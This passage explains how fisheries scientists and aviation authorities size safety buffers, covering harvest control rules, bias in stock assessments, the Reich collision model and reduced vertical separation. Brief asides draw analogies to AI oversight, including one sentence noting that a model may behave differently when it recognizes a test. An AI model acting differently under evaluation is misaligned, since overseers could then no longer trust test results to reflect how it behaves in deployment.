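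Across 69 ICES stocks, Albertsen and colleagues found that $B_{\text{lim}}$ ranged from 1.3 to 38 per cent of the estimated unfished stock, with half the limits below 10 per cent. Species differ in how well they withstand fishing, so some spread is reasonable, but a range this wide also reflects inconsistent methods. New Zealand is stricter, with a "hard limit", at which managers consider closing the fishery, that is never below 10 per cent of the unfished stock. Its "soft limit", which triggers a formal rebuilding plan, is never below 20 per cent.

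Albertsen and colleagues recommended that ICES use a breakpoint only where the data show one clearly, and otherwise set $B_{\text{lim}}$ at 10 to 25 per cent of the unfished stock, depending on the species. *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022) reports that scientists at a second workshop could not agree to this. About two thirds of the main stocks would have received a percentage limit, which is only as reliable as the estimate of the unfished stock. New Zealand's fisheries are young enough for scientists to have a plausible estimate, but people have fished North Sea cod for so long that nobody knows how many there would be without fishing.

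A percentage limit is partly a convention, and better data would not entirely change that. Many biologists think recruitment declines smoothly as the spawning stock shrinks. A smooth decline has no breakpoint, so somebody has to decide how much decline counts as impairment. The commission that manages tropical tuna in the eastern Pacific chose a 50 per cent decline in recruitment, which it calculated would occur when the stock fell to about 7 per cent of its unfished level. The same problem of vagueness arises when an AI assistant's advice gradually becomes control, but that case lacks a scale like the one fisheries scientists use to mark their choice.

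The two-line fit may also overestimate recruitment in very small stocks. It assumes that each tonne of spawners produces as many recruits at 1,000 tonnes as at 50,000. In some species the survivors of a depleted stock reproduce less well, for example because they have trouble finding mates. Biologists call this an Allee effect, and it can keep a stock small even after fishing stops. In its report *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (2024), which covers more than 20 stocks, ICES recommends checking for an Allee effect when defining $B_{\text{lim}}$.

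### From the limit to the precautionary level

The width of the ICES buffer depends on the uncertainty of the stock estimate. Magnusson (2022), in *Bpa from Blim*, gives the formula as

$$B_{\text{pa}} = B_{\text{lim}} \times \exp(1.645\,\sigma).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of the logarithm of spawning biomass in the latest year of the assessment. When $\sigma$ is small, it is close to a percentage error, so a $\sigma$ of 0.2 means the estimate is typically wrong by about 20 per cent. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5 per cent of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

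Suppose $B_{\text{lim}}$ is 100,000 tonnes and $\sigma$ is 0.2. Then

$$B_{\text{pa}} = 100{,}000 \times \exp(0.329) \approx 139{,}000 \text{ tonnes}.$$

If the assessment then puts the stock at exactly 139,000 tonnes, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is already below 100,000. That probability reflects uncertainty about the present stock, not the chance that the stock will collapse or drop below the limit next year. The calculation also treats $B_{\text{lim}}$ as exact, so the buffer does not allow for error in the limit itself.

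In structural reliability terms, a stock at $B_{\text{pa}}$ is 1.645 standard deviations from its limit, while European building codes aim for 3.8. A smaller margin is easier to justify in fisheries because a stock that falls below $B_{\text{lim}}$ can often recover if fishing stops soon enough, whereas a building that passes its limit collapses. Scientists also reassess many stocks every year, so they can correct mistakes.

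### Cutting the catch as the stock falls

Fisheries managers write their response rule as a formula, called a harvest control rule, which converts the estimated stock into an allowed rate of fishing. The ICES rule starts from $F_{\text{MSY}}$, the fishing rate that should give the largest average catch that a stock can sustain indefinitely. As Winker and colleagues describe it, the advised rate $F$ for a stock of estimated size $B$ is

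$$F = \begin{cases} F_{\text{MSY}} & \text{if } B \ge B_{\text{trigger}} \\ F_{\text{MSY}} \times B / B_{\text{trigger}} & \text{if } B_{\text{lim}} \le B < B_{\text{trigger}} \\ 0 & \text{if } B < B_{\text{lim}} \end{cases}$$

For most stocks ICES sets $B_{\text{trigger}}$ equal to $B_{\text{pa}}$. Suppose the stock with a $B_{\text{pa}}$ of 139,000 tonnes has an $F_{\text{MSY}}$ of 0.3, a rate that would remove about 26 per cent of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. At 139,000 tonnes or more, the fleet may fish at the full rate. At 120,000 tonnes the rate drops to 0.26. The stock is then only 14 per cent smaller than at 139,000 tonnes, but the catch is about a quarter lower because the fleet takes a smaller share of a smaller stock.

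Just above the limit, at 101,000 tonnes, the rule still allows a fishing rate of 0.22, nearly three quarters of the full rate. At 99,000 tonnes the rate is zero, so a small error in the stock estimate can determine whether a fleet may fish. Canada's default rule avoids this jump. It starts to cut the fishing rate when the stock falls to 80 per cent of the level that supports the largest sustainable catch, and lowers it in a straight line to zero at 40 per cent, the Canadian limit. Halfway through the Canadian buffer the rate has fallen by half, compared with 14 per cent halfway through the ICES buffer in the example.

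### The American rule

In 2006 the US Congress required the eight regional councils that manage federal fisheries to set annual catch limits and to allow for scientific uncertainty. The councils start from the *overfishing limit*, which is the catch that would result from fishing the present stock at $F_{\text{MSY}}$. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, explain how the Pacific council reduces it. The council chooses $P^*$, the chance it will accept that the allowed catch exceeds the true overfishing limit, and the allowed catch is

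$$\text{allowed catch} = \text{overfishing limit} \times \exp\!\left(\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P^*)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(P^*)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $P^*$ of the area to its left. It is zero when $P^*$ is 0.5 and negative when $P^*$ is smaller, so a more cautious council gets a larger cut. With a $\sigma$ of 0.36, the value that Ralston and colleagues recommended, a $P^*$ of 0.45 gives

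$$\exp(0.36 \times -0.126) \approx 0.956,$$

which is a cut of about 4 per cent. A $P^*$ of 0.40 gives 0.913, a cut of about 9 per cent. If the estimated overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes, the fleet may take about 9,560 tonnes in the first case and 9,130 in the second.

The ICES buffer uses the same mathematics, since multiplying by $\exp(1.645\,\sigma)$ is the same as dividing by the American factor for a $P^*$ of 0.05. An American council that chose 0.05 would have to cut the catch by 45 per cent. But the two rules address different risks, so this comparison doesn't show that ICES is far more careful. The ICES rule is meant to keep the spawning stock from becoming too small to reproduce properly. The American formula is meant to prevent too large a catch in a given year, which a large stock can survive. Albertsen and colleagues point out that an American stock can be undergoing overfishing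 while it is still abundant, or even growing. A separate American rule requires a rebuilding plan for depleted stocks, typically once a stock falls below half the level that supports the largest sustainable catch.

Other bodies have chosen different levels of caution for different harms. The International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales calculates a range of possible catch limits and picks one close to the 40th percentile. The United States sets how many marine mammals people may kill before managers must act, and bases that number on the 20th percentile of the population estimate.

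Under the Pacific council's formula, scientists estimate $\sigma$, a measure of how wrong the assessments tend to be, and the council chooses $P^*$, the level of risk it will accept. Anyone who thinks the buffer is too narrow can see which of the two numbers to dispute. AI developers could divide the work on a capability threshold in the same way. Evaluators would report how much results vary across repeated tests of the same model, and a board or a regulator would decide what chance of error to accept.

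The division is not entirely clear-cut, because scientists must decide which errors to count in $\sigma$. Leaving one out narrows the buffer, as would choosing a higher $P^*$.

### How uncertain is an assessment?

An assessment model's estimate of its own error is usually too small because it leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure and about any values that scientists fixed in advance, such as the rate at which fish die of natural causes. Scientists tend to fix more values when they have less data. Ralston and colleagues note that, as a result, a poorly studied species can appear to have a more certain assessment than a well-studied one.

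They therefore measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed, using repeated assessments of 17 species off the US west coast, 15 of them groundfish. For each year, they compared each biomass estimate with that year's average on a logarithmic scale, then pooled the deviations over 20 years and all the stocks. The deviations had a standard deviation of 0.36, equivalent to an error of about 37 per cent, while the models' own estimates of error averaged 18 per cent.

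Pacific whiting is among the best-studied fish on that coast, but scientists who assessed it 15 times in 18 years produced estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the smallest stated errors of the 17 stocks, at 9 per cent, and the largest disagreement between assessments. The estimate changed greatly in one of its three assessments, after new information suggested that fishing gear catches medium-sized fish better than large ones. If a model assumes otherwise, its stated error does not include this mistake, because all its calculations rest on the assumption.

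The deviations are not independent, because successive assessments share most of their data, and assessments that share a mistake will agree with one another. Ralston and colleagues call 0.36 a lower bound partly for this reason, and partly because it omits the effects of a changing climate and errors in forecasting the stock and estimating $F_{\text{MSY}}$. Their choice of statistical method mattered less. Three ways of measuring the disagreement gave average values between 0.31 and 0.38, which correspond to cuts of 7 to 9 per cent at a $P^*$ of 0.40.

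*Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management* (Privitera-Johnson 2019) revised the calculation for the same coast. The new method compares projections of the overfishing limit, the quantity the council reduces, and includes uncertainty about future recruitment. If $\sigma$ rose from 0.36 to 0.5, for example, the cut at a $P^*$ of 0.40 would grow from 9 to 12 per cent, even if the council's attitude to risk stayed the same.

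These findings matter for ICES too, because the $\sigma$ in the formula for $B_{\text{pa}}$ comes from within a single assessment. Suppose the assessment reports 0.2 but the real uncertainty is 0.36, as on the US west coast. With a $B_{\text{lim}}$ of 100,000 tonnes, a stock estimated at 139,000 tonnes then has an 18 per cent chance of being below the limit, rather than the intended 5 per cent. To restore the 5 per cent, ICES would have to raise $B_{\text{pa}}$ to about 181,000 tonnes. European assessments may disagree less than American ones, but the problem is probably not confined to the US west coast. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample of 230 stocks worldwide, estimates for the same year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average from one assessment to another.

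### Errors that lean towards optimism

The formulas for $B_{\text{pa}}$ and the American catch limit assume that assessments are as likely to be too low as too high. Edgar and colleagues tested this by checking earlier assessments against later ones. A later assessment should usually be more accurate about a past year, partly because catches made since then show how many fish must have been alive. The team compared 756 estimates of spawning biomass that were current when published with the figures for the same years in each stock's most recent assessment. They expressed each biomass as a share of the largest on record for that stock.

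The earlier assessments overestimated 66 per cent of stocks, and the average overestimate was 11.5 per cent. The original figure was more than one and a half times the later one in 17 per cent of cases, and more than double in 8.5 per cent.

The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, which Edgar and colleagues define as those below 10 per cent of their historical maximum. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimated size of these stocks was half the original figure. For healthy stocks, the original estimates had been about a fifth too low. The buffer is therefore least reliable for collapsed stocks, where managers need it most. If an assessment puts a collapsing stock at twice its true size, an estimate of 139,000 tonnes means a true stock of about 70,000, well below a limit of 100,000.

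Managers also saw recoveries that had not happened. In depleted stocks, the overestimate was concentrated in the latest year of each assessment, and later work corrected the earlier years, so a stock that had stayed level appeared to be rising. Managers who saw this rise would think that the stock was larger than it was and that their current rules were working. Edgar and colleagues call these cases phantom recoveries. After correcting the latest assessments for the biases they had found, they estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, 85 per cent more than the 13 shown in the assessments.

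There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The latest assessment is itself an estimate, because nobody knows the true number of fish. The contrast between depleted and healthy stocks could also arise partly from how the team sorted them. If a stock's latest assessment is too low, the stock is more likely to be classed as depleted, and its earlier assessments will look too high by comparison. Edgar and colleagues got much the same result when they reclassified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, so sorting is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, and it cannot explain the average overestimate across all 230 stocks.

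Other fisheries scientists disagreed about what the study implied for managers. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, supported the study and argued that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how quickly they recover. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington, in an article carried by Saving Seafood (2024), replied that many of the recommended remedies were "already in place" and that many managers already look back at past trends. His reply concerns the remedies and does not rebut the measured bias. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that the bias had shrunk in more recent assessments, which suggests that existing remedies have not been enough on average, though some fisheries may have solved the problem.

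Widening the buffer does not work well against this kind of bias. Scientists could subtract a constant error, but this one grows as a stock declines, so a buffer wide enough for a collapsing stock would close many healthy fisheries. Edgar and colleagues recommend reducing the error itself, for instance with surveys that do not depend on commercial catches and with an independent "red team" that argues for the pessimistic reading of the data.

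### Testing the rules by simulation

Fisheries scientists can use management strategy evaluation to test a harvest control rule in a computer simulation before anyone fishes by it. A model represents the real stock, and the simulation generates an estimate of the stock's size with a realistic error. The rule sets a catch from this estimate, the model subtracts the catch from the stock, and the next year begins. After hundreds of runs, each covering many simulated years, the scientists calculate how often the stock fell below $B_{\text{lim}}$ and how much fish the fleet caught.

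Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management*, tested more than 80 rules in this way on three stocks with different life histories. Some rules cut fishing when the stock fell below a set biomass, as the ICES rule does. Others reduced the catch in proportion to scientific uncertainty, as the American rule does. Both methods lowered the risk of overfishing but sacrificed some catch, and certain combinations gave a better trade-off than others. The best choice depended on the species and how uncertain the assessments were.

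In a second 5 per cent test, ICES lowers its recommended fishing rate if simulations show more than a 5 per cent chance that the stock will fall below $B_{\text{lim}}$ in the long run. ICES has run this test with a program called EQSIM for about three quarters of its data-rich stocks. Winker and colleagues suspected that EQSIM was too simple. It leaves out the delay between collecting data and setting a catch limit. The limit for 2026, for example, comes from an assessment made in 2025 with data that end in 2024. EQSIM also cannot handle a model that treats male and female fish separately.

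The simulations ran each rule 1,000 times for the two anglerfish, the pollack and the seabream, and included the delay and the yearly assessment error. For three of the four stocks, the fishing rate that had passed in EQSIM broke the 5 per cent rule.

| Stock | Rate approved by EQSIM | Rate supported by the fuller simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 |
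| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 |

The seabream passed the 5 per cent test at the EQSIM rate, but that rate was higher than the one its assessment model gave for the largest sustainable catch. Both programs described the pollack in the same simple way, without separate sexes, so the way EQSIM handles yearly advice probably caused the failure. A rule can thus look safe in a simulation because the simulated managers learn about the stock sooner than real ones do.

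Four stocks are too few to show how often EQSIM goes wrong. Albertsen and colleagues describe an earlier test that covered 68 stocks. The ICES rule was the least robust of the rules tested when scientists had misjudged the relation between spawners and recruits, and it gave the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk. Cardinale and Winker also edited the report on that test, so the two results are not fully independent. Lordan and colleagues record that participants in the second workshop wanted more work on the simulations before ICES adopted the conclusions drawn from them.

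Even the fuller simulation tested the rule under favourable conditions. Winker and colleagues used one model of each stock and left out the lasting optimism that Edgar and colleagues had measured. Their simulated fleets also caught what the advice allowed, whereas real governments sometimes set quotas above the advice. *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability* (Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues, 2021) documented that ICES also revises its reference points. A developer who tested an AI boundary constraint by simulation would face the same difficulty more acutely, because the simulated system would have to search for gaps in the rule as hard as the real one.

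The simulations also showed that fishing these four stocks at about 60 per cent of the EQSIM rate reduced the long-term catch by only around 5 per cent, because a lightly fished stock is larger and each day at sea brings in more. The spawning stock was 20 per cent larger for pollack, 50 per cent larger for seabream and nearly 80 per cent larger for the two anglerfish. Winker and colleagues therefore want ICES to treat $F_{\text{MSY}}$ as a ceiling for its advice instead of a target.

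## Separation minima between aircraft

Fisheries managers have to estimate both their limit and their distance from it. Air traffic controllers only have to estimate the distance, because their limit is a collision, which is clearly defined. They don't know exactly where each aircraft is, since radars and altimeters have errors and a pilot may mishear an instruction. Controllers therefore keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, called a separation minimum, which is the outer edge of the buffer. When two aircraft are about to come closer than that, the controller has to turn one of them or change its altitude.

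Aviation authorities have set these minima in two ways. Some are based on the judgement of pilots and controllers, who agree on a distance they trust. For others, an authority states how many fatal accidents it will tolerate, measures how far aircraft stray from their assigned positions, and uses a risk model to calculate whether a given distance is enough. Either method can produce a safe minimum, but with a risk model the authority can also work out what would have to be true before it could reduce that minimum.

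### How controllers came to use three and five miles

Before radar, controllers separated aircraft mainly by time, using known speeds and the positions that pilots reported. The first civilian control tower with radar opened in Indianapolis in 1946. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998) traces the radar minima that followed. An early manual set the minimum at three nautical miles to the side of aircraft waiting to land and two miles on final approach. The two-mile minimum was perhaps chosen because DC-3 airliners that far apart would land 72 seconds apart, which left time to clear the runway. By 1950 officials had settled on three miles for both cases after consulting the users of Washington National Airport.

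The American air forces already used a three-mile minimum, mainly to stop two blips from merging on the radar screen. One account describes the civilian figure as a compromise between controllers, who wanted a smaller distance, and pilots, who wanted a larger one. The five-mile minimum for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar appeared in 1953, almost certainly because distant aircraft made wider marks on the screen. Thompson (1997), in *Terminal Area Separation Standards*, found no specific analysis behind either number. An unpublished staff study at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had concluded in the early 1970s that "no rationale exists" for them. The study then constructed a rationale by assuming the worst expected radar accuracy, drawing a zone around each aircraft that would contain it 95 per cent of the time, and adding a mile, chosen by judgement, as a "safety valve".

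A buffer sized for one danger may be too small for another. Every aircraft leaves a wake of spinning air behind each wingtip. Few people considered this important until very large jets arrived in 1969. In January 1970 an interim American rule required other aircraft to stay 10 miles behind a Boeing 747. A month later, after experiments, the distance was reduced to five miles and the rule was extended to other large jets. In 1972 a DC-9 flying two miles behind a larger DC-10 crashed at Fort Worth, and investigators blamed the DC-10's wake. Controllers now have both a radar minimum and a wake minimum, and apply whichever is larger.

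In the late 1980s the FAA reduced the three-mile minimum to two and a half miles for certain aircraft on final approach at approved airports. Thompson notes that an analysis supported this change. Controllers still generally start the approach with three miles between aircraft, because the leading aircraft slows first and the one behind gets closer.

Elsewhere, the three- and five-mile minima remain in the FAA's current instructions to controllers (*Section 5. Radar Separation*). *Air Traffic Control Separation Minima* (2011) discusses why the critical minima have hardly changed for decades. FAA/EUROCONTROL suggest that people thought they were adequate and that a rigorous analysis would have been a major undertaking. A minimum without a derivation is also hard to revise, because it has no stated assumptions to check against better radar.

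### The Reich model

Authorities began using mathematical models earlier for flights over the ocean, where no controller was watching on radar to correct an error. *Mathematical Approaches To Evaluating Aircraft Vertical Separation Standards* (Gilsinn and Shier, 1976) explains the best-known model, which Reich proposed in 1966. Reich's model treats each aircraft as a rectangular box with the aircraft's length, width and height, and counts a collision when two boxes overlap in all three directions at once.

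Suppose two aircraft fly the same route, one assigned a height 1,000 feet above the other. To collide, they must overlap along the route, overlap sideways, and have height errors that close the 1,000-foot gap. If the errors in the three directions are independent, the probability of all three overlaps at one moment is the product of the probabilities of each.

Relative speed matters because the model has to count collisions, not the share of time that boxes spend in overlap. Let $\lambda_r$ be the size of a box in direction $r$. Two boxes start to overlap when their centres are $\lambda_r$ apart and stop when they are $\lambda_r$ apart on the other side. At a relative speed of $|\dot r|$, this takes $2\lambda_r/|\dot r|$. If $P_r$ is the share of time that the boxes overlap in this direction, the number of overlaps per hour is

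$$N_r = P_r \times \frac{|\dot r|}{2\lambda_r}.$$

A collision begins when two boxes that already overlap in two directions start to overlap in the third. It can therefore start along the route ($x$), from the side ($y$) or from above or below ($z$), and the model adds the three cases:

$$\text{collisions per hour} = N_x P_y P_z + N_y P_x P_z + N_z P_x P_y.$$

The hardest part is finding the probability of large errors. Two aircraft assigned heights 1,000 feet apart can collide only if at least one of them is far from its assigned height, so the risk depends on the tails of the error distribution, as in structural reliability. Reich calculated the risk for three assumed tail shapes and reported a range. The most pessimistic shape put all the large errors exactly at the neighbouring aircraft's height. Gilsinn and Shier thought the most likely cause of long tails was human blunders, such as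 a pilot setting the altimeter to the wrong pressure.

### Halving the vertical separation

The main test of this approach was a proposal to halve the vertical separation between aircraft at high altitude. Altimeters sense air pressure and become less accurate as aircraft climb, so in 1960 authorities raised the vertical minimum above flight level 290 (about 29,000 feet) from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. According to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) from ICAO, the UN body that sets aviation standards, the choice of this level was based more on how high aircraft then flew than on measurements.

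Jets burn the least fuel within a narrow band of heights, and after the fuel shortages of the 1970s airlines wanted the missing levels back. Earlier attempts to reduce the minimum had failed mainly because nobody had a clear method for assessing the risk, and everyone accepted that operational judgement alone was not enough. In 1982 several countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, began large studies. *Operational Research and Development* describes the American programme, which had to assess both how aircraft performed and how they might perform under a new standard. An ICAO panel concluded in 1988 that a 1,000-foot minimum was technically feasible. The reduced minimum, which now applies between flight levels 290 and 410, was introduced in the North Atlantic in March 1997 and later in the rest of the world.

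Japan did so for its domestic airspace in September 2005. Amai and Nagaoka, in *Airspace Safety Assessment for Implementation of the Japanese Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation*, estimated the risk beforehand. For aircraft on the same route at neighbouring levels, their version of the Reich model is

$$N_{az} = P_z(S_z) \times P_y(0) \times N_{\text{pass}} \times K,$$

$$K = 1 + \frac{\lambda_x}{2V}\left(\frac{|\dot y|}{\lambda_y} + \frac{|\dot z|}{\lambda_z}\right).$$

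$N_{az}$ is the expected number of fatal accidents per flight hour, and $K$ corrects for collisions that start from the side, above, or below. The table defines the other symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| $S_z$ | Planned vertical separation | 1,000 feet |
| $P_z(S_z)$ | Probability that two aircraft with this planned separation overlap in height | $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
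| $P_y(0)$ | Probability that two aircraft on the same route overlap sideways | 0.091 |
| $N_{\text{pass}}$ | Passing frequency: aircraft passed at neighbouring levels per flight hour | 0.89 |
| $\lambda_x, \lambda_y, \lambda_z$ | Average length, width and height of an aircraft | 67, 59 and 19 metres |
| $V$ | Average speed along the route | 480 knots |
| $\lvert\dot y\rvert$ | Average relative sideways speed of two aircraft | 11.6 knots |
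| $\lvert\dot z\rvert$ | Average relative vertical speed of two aircraft | 1.5 knots |

Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds overlap along the route for about a quarter of a second. They have almost no time to drift into each other, so $K$ is only 1.02. When one aircraft overtakes another at a relative speed of 29 knots, they overlap for nine seconds, and the corresponding factor is 1.64. The passing frequency of 0.89 already includes overtakings, converted into an equivalent number of head-on passings. It also counts both aircraft in each passing, so the result is in fatal accidents, with two for every collision:

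$$N_{az} = 1.7\times10^{-8} \times 0.091 \times 0.89 \times 1.02 \approx 1.4\times10^{-9}.$$

Crossing routes add about $0.1 \times 10^{-9}$, which brings the total to $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ after rounding. This is the *technical risk*, the risk from aircraft that fail to hold their assigned height accurately. Amai and Nagaoka used the highest monthly passing frequency of the year. They had no height measurements for the Japanese fleet, so they assumed that it only just met the international standard for $P_z$. Results from elsewhere suggested that the real value was lower.

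### The target level of safety

Authorities judge such a number by comparing it with a *target level of safety*, the accident rate they are willing to accept. FAA/EUROCONTROL trace the idea to the British Air Registration Board, which had to decide in the late 1950s whether to approve automatic landing. The board calculated from nearly twenty landing accidents that airlines had about one per million landings. It then required the new system to fail no more than once in ten million landings, and assumed that every failure would be fatal. The board understood that such calculations reveal little about absolute safety and are more useful for comparing designs. Structural engineers likewise treat their failure probabilities as notional.

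For the vertical minimum, countries mostly took historical accident rates, projected improvements to about 2000, and allotted a share of the remaining risk to vertical collisions. The results ranged from $1 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per flight hour. The ICAO panel chose $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for technical risk. The North Atlantic planners later added an overall target of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for loss of vertical separation from any cause, including pilot and controller errors.

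Since each collision counts as two accidents, the overall target allows one collision in 400 million flight hours. Aircraft in the Japanese airspace flew about 674,000 hours a year, so the target would allow one collision about every 600 years. Authorities have to judge compliance from the model and its inputs, because collisions this rare can't be checked against their own accident records.

A target can also be too strict. Brooker (2004), in *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, reviewed the targets for en route radar separation and found the existing one over-cautious. Brooker argued that dividing the acceptable risk consistently among its causes led to a target of $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ fatal accidents per flying hour. This also agreed with European guidance on system failures that lead to catastrophic accidents. The figure is lower than either vertical target, but it covers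 a different part of the total risk, so the comparison does not show that radar separation is safer. An over-cautious target can keep aircraft further apart than they need to be, which takes up airspace that other flights could use.

### Keeping inaccurate aircraft out

ICAO used the collision formula in reverse to decide how accurately aircraft had to fly to use the new separation minimum of 1,000 feet. It assumed busy future airspace, with 2.5 head-on passings per flight hour and a 0.058 probability of sideways overlap. The product of these two numbers is 0.145, so meeting the technical target of $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ required a probability of vertical overlap of no more than about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

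A region where aircraft pass each other less often may accept a higher probability of sideways overlap, as long as the product of passing frequency and that probability stays within 0.145. The probability of vertical overlap must not exceed $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ in any region, regardless of traffic. ICAO also warns against relying on a fleet that performs better than this, because new aircraft only have to meet the standard and could erode the extra margin.

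Manufacturers and regulators could not test an aircraft directly for a probability this small, so ICAO translated it into limits on height errors across all aircraft. In *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*, Moek and Smeltink (2005) checked the aircraft expected to fly over Africa and the Indian Ocean against these limits.

| Size of height error | Permitted, per million | Estimated for Africa, per million |
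|---|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2,000 | 1,140 |
| More than 500 feet | 3.5 | 12.8 |
| More than 650 feet | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 0.017 | 0.0083 |

The fleet failed two of the four requirements. Moek and Smeltink argued that ICAO had derived the requirements from one particular family of distributions, and that other distributions could fail some of them and still meet the overall standard. This explanation is plausible, and European analysts had run into the same difficulty. But their estimate of the probability of vertical overlap, $1.61 \times 10^{-8}$, was only 5 per cent below the permitted $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$, and that probability depends on very rare errors.

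In the same data, the estimated probability of vertical overlap depends heavily on the tails of the error distribution. A normal distribution with the same share of errors above 300 feet would give a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, some 50,000 times smaller than the estimate from the fitted distributions.

The estimates came largely from height monitoring. Ground stations, or portable GPS units carried on board, compare an aircraft's actual height with the height its altimeter reports. These measurements revealed differences between aircraft types that cockpit displays would not show. In the European data that Moek and Smeltink used, Airbus A330s flew on average 47 feet higher than their altimeters indicated, and Boeing 747-400s flew 55 to 61 feet lower. If a 747 flies one level above an A330, their average separation is only about 900 feet.

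ICAO classes an aircraft as non-compliant if monitoring finds a total height error of 300 feet or more, or an altimeter-system error of at least 245 feet. National authorities approve each aircraft or group of identical aircraft and check the operator's maintenance. Even a dent near the pressure sensor can disturb the reading, so an aircraft that once passed may not stay accurate. Regional agencies keep registers of approved aircraft, and controllers can refuse clearance to unapproved aircraft or give them wider separation. Crews must compare their altimeters every hour, and two must agree within 200 feet. If the required equipment fails before the aircraft enters the airspace, the pilot must request a route that avoids it.

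Excluding inaccurate aircraft improves safety more than slightly raising average accuracy, since large errors produce nearly all of the technical risk. Monitoring also gives aviation an advantage over bridge design and fisheries, because every measured flight adds information about height errors without bringing anyone near a collision. Errors close to 1,000 feet are still so rare that analysts have to extrapolate to estimate how often they occur. AI developers would face a further difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas an altimeter has the same error whether or not anyone is measuring it.

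### Flying at the wrong level

An altimeter error of 100 feet leaves most of the vertical separation between aircraft intact. But an aircraft that flies at the wrong level can lose all of that separation at once, and then only its sideways position and timing protect it from a collision.

Since July 2004 Japan has required pilots and controllers to report unintended height deviations of 300 feet or more. In two of the five reports that Amai and Nagaoka used, someone had passed on the wrong flight level and an aircraft was 4,000 feet from its correct height, once for 10 seconds and once for two minutes. In the other three, aircraft strayed by 400 or 500 feet for less than a minute. Two of those three deviations happened while pilots were responding to a collision avoidance system, so this precaution slightly increased the risk of a different collision.

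Amai and Nagaoka calculated the risk by multiplying the length of each deviation by the probability of vertical overlap during it. They assumed that an aircraft 4,000 feet from its assigned level was at a level assigned to another aircraft. The probability of vertical overlap between two aircraft at the same level is 0.54. An aircraft that strays 400 feet towards its neighbour is still 600 feet away, and the probability falls to 0.00027, which is 2,000 times lower. The two large deviations lasted 130 seconds in total and contributed about 70 seconds of expected overlap. The three smaller ones contributed 0.04 seconds.

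Those 70 seconds, spread over a year's 674,000 flight hours, gave a probability of vertical overlap of $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$, 1.7 times the figure assumed for all ordinary height-keeping errors. The resulting *operational risk*, including crossing routes, was $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$. Adding the technical risk of $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ gave a total of $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$, below the overall target of $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

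The result is less secure than it looks because a single two-minute error accounted for about 92 per cent of the operational risk. One more error like it that year would have raised the total to about $6.5 \times 10^{-9}$, well above the target. The estimate also depends on people reporting their mistakes, and some air traffic facilities have misclassified separation errors, so one missing report could have changed whether the estimate met the target.

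In the African assessment, Moek and Smeltink found that the region's estimated risk met the technical target but exceeded the overall one. They thought under-reporting had probably affected the estimate, and they called for better reporting and significant measures to reduce the number of incidents. More accurate altimeters would not have brought the overall risk within its target.

ICAO does not expect a smaller separation minimum to make operational errors more frequent, but it can make them more dangerous. When flight levels were 2,000 feet apart, an aircraft that strayed by 1,000 feet ended up halfway between two levels, whereas with levels 1,000 feet apart, it ends up at a level where another aircraft may be flying. ICAO therefore tells regional planners to prevent any rise in operational risk, and to find the causes and act if total risk exceeds the target. A separation minimum that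 passed its assessment can fail later if traffic grows or errors become more common.

### When better navigation adds risk

More accurate sideways navigation can raise the risk of collision, even though more accurate height-keeping lowers it. Two aircraft on the same route are supposed to follow its centre line. If one is at the wrong height, a sideways error of a few hundred metres may be all that keeps them apart. Sideways error therefore acts as a buffer, and satellite navigation removes much of it.

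ICAO's figure of 0.058 for sideways overlap assumes that aircraft stray from the centre line with a standard deviation of 0.3 nautical miles, or about 550 metres. If every aircraft instead strayed with a standard deviation of 55 metres, the probability of sideways overlap would rise to about 0.55, assuming normally distributed errors and aircraft as wide as those in the Japanese study. If the other Japanese inputs stayed the same, the technical risk on a shared route would be $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$, more than three times the target. The same change would multiply the risk from wrong-level errors by six.

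ICAO had chosen 0.3 miles to allow for future improvements in navigation, but some aircraft were already more accurate. In the best-fitting distribution for one Japanese route in 2001 and 2002, about four fifths of the observations had a standard deviation of 0.13 miles, and the rest were much more widely spread. As a result, the Japanese probability of sideways overlap, 0.091, was 1.6 times ICAO's figure. Japan still met the technical target because its aircraft passed one another less often than ICAO had assumed. At 2.5 passings per hour, the technical risk would have been about $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$, above the limit.

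AI systems could lose safety margin in a similar way. Many copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which people who use different tools and methods rarely do.

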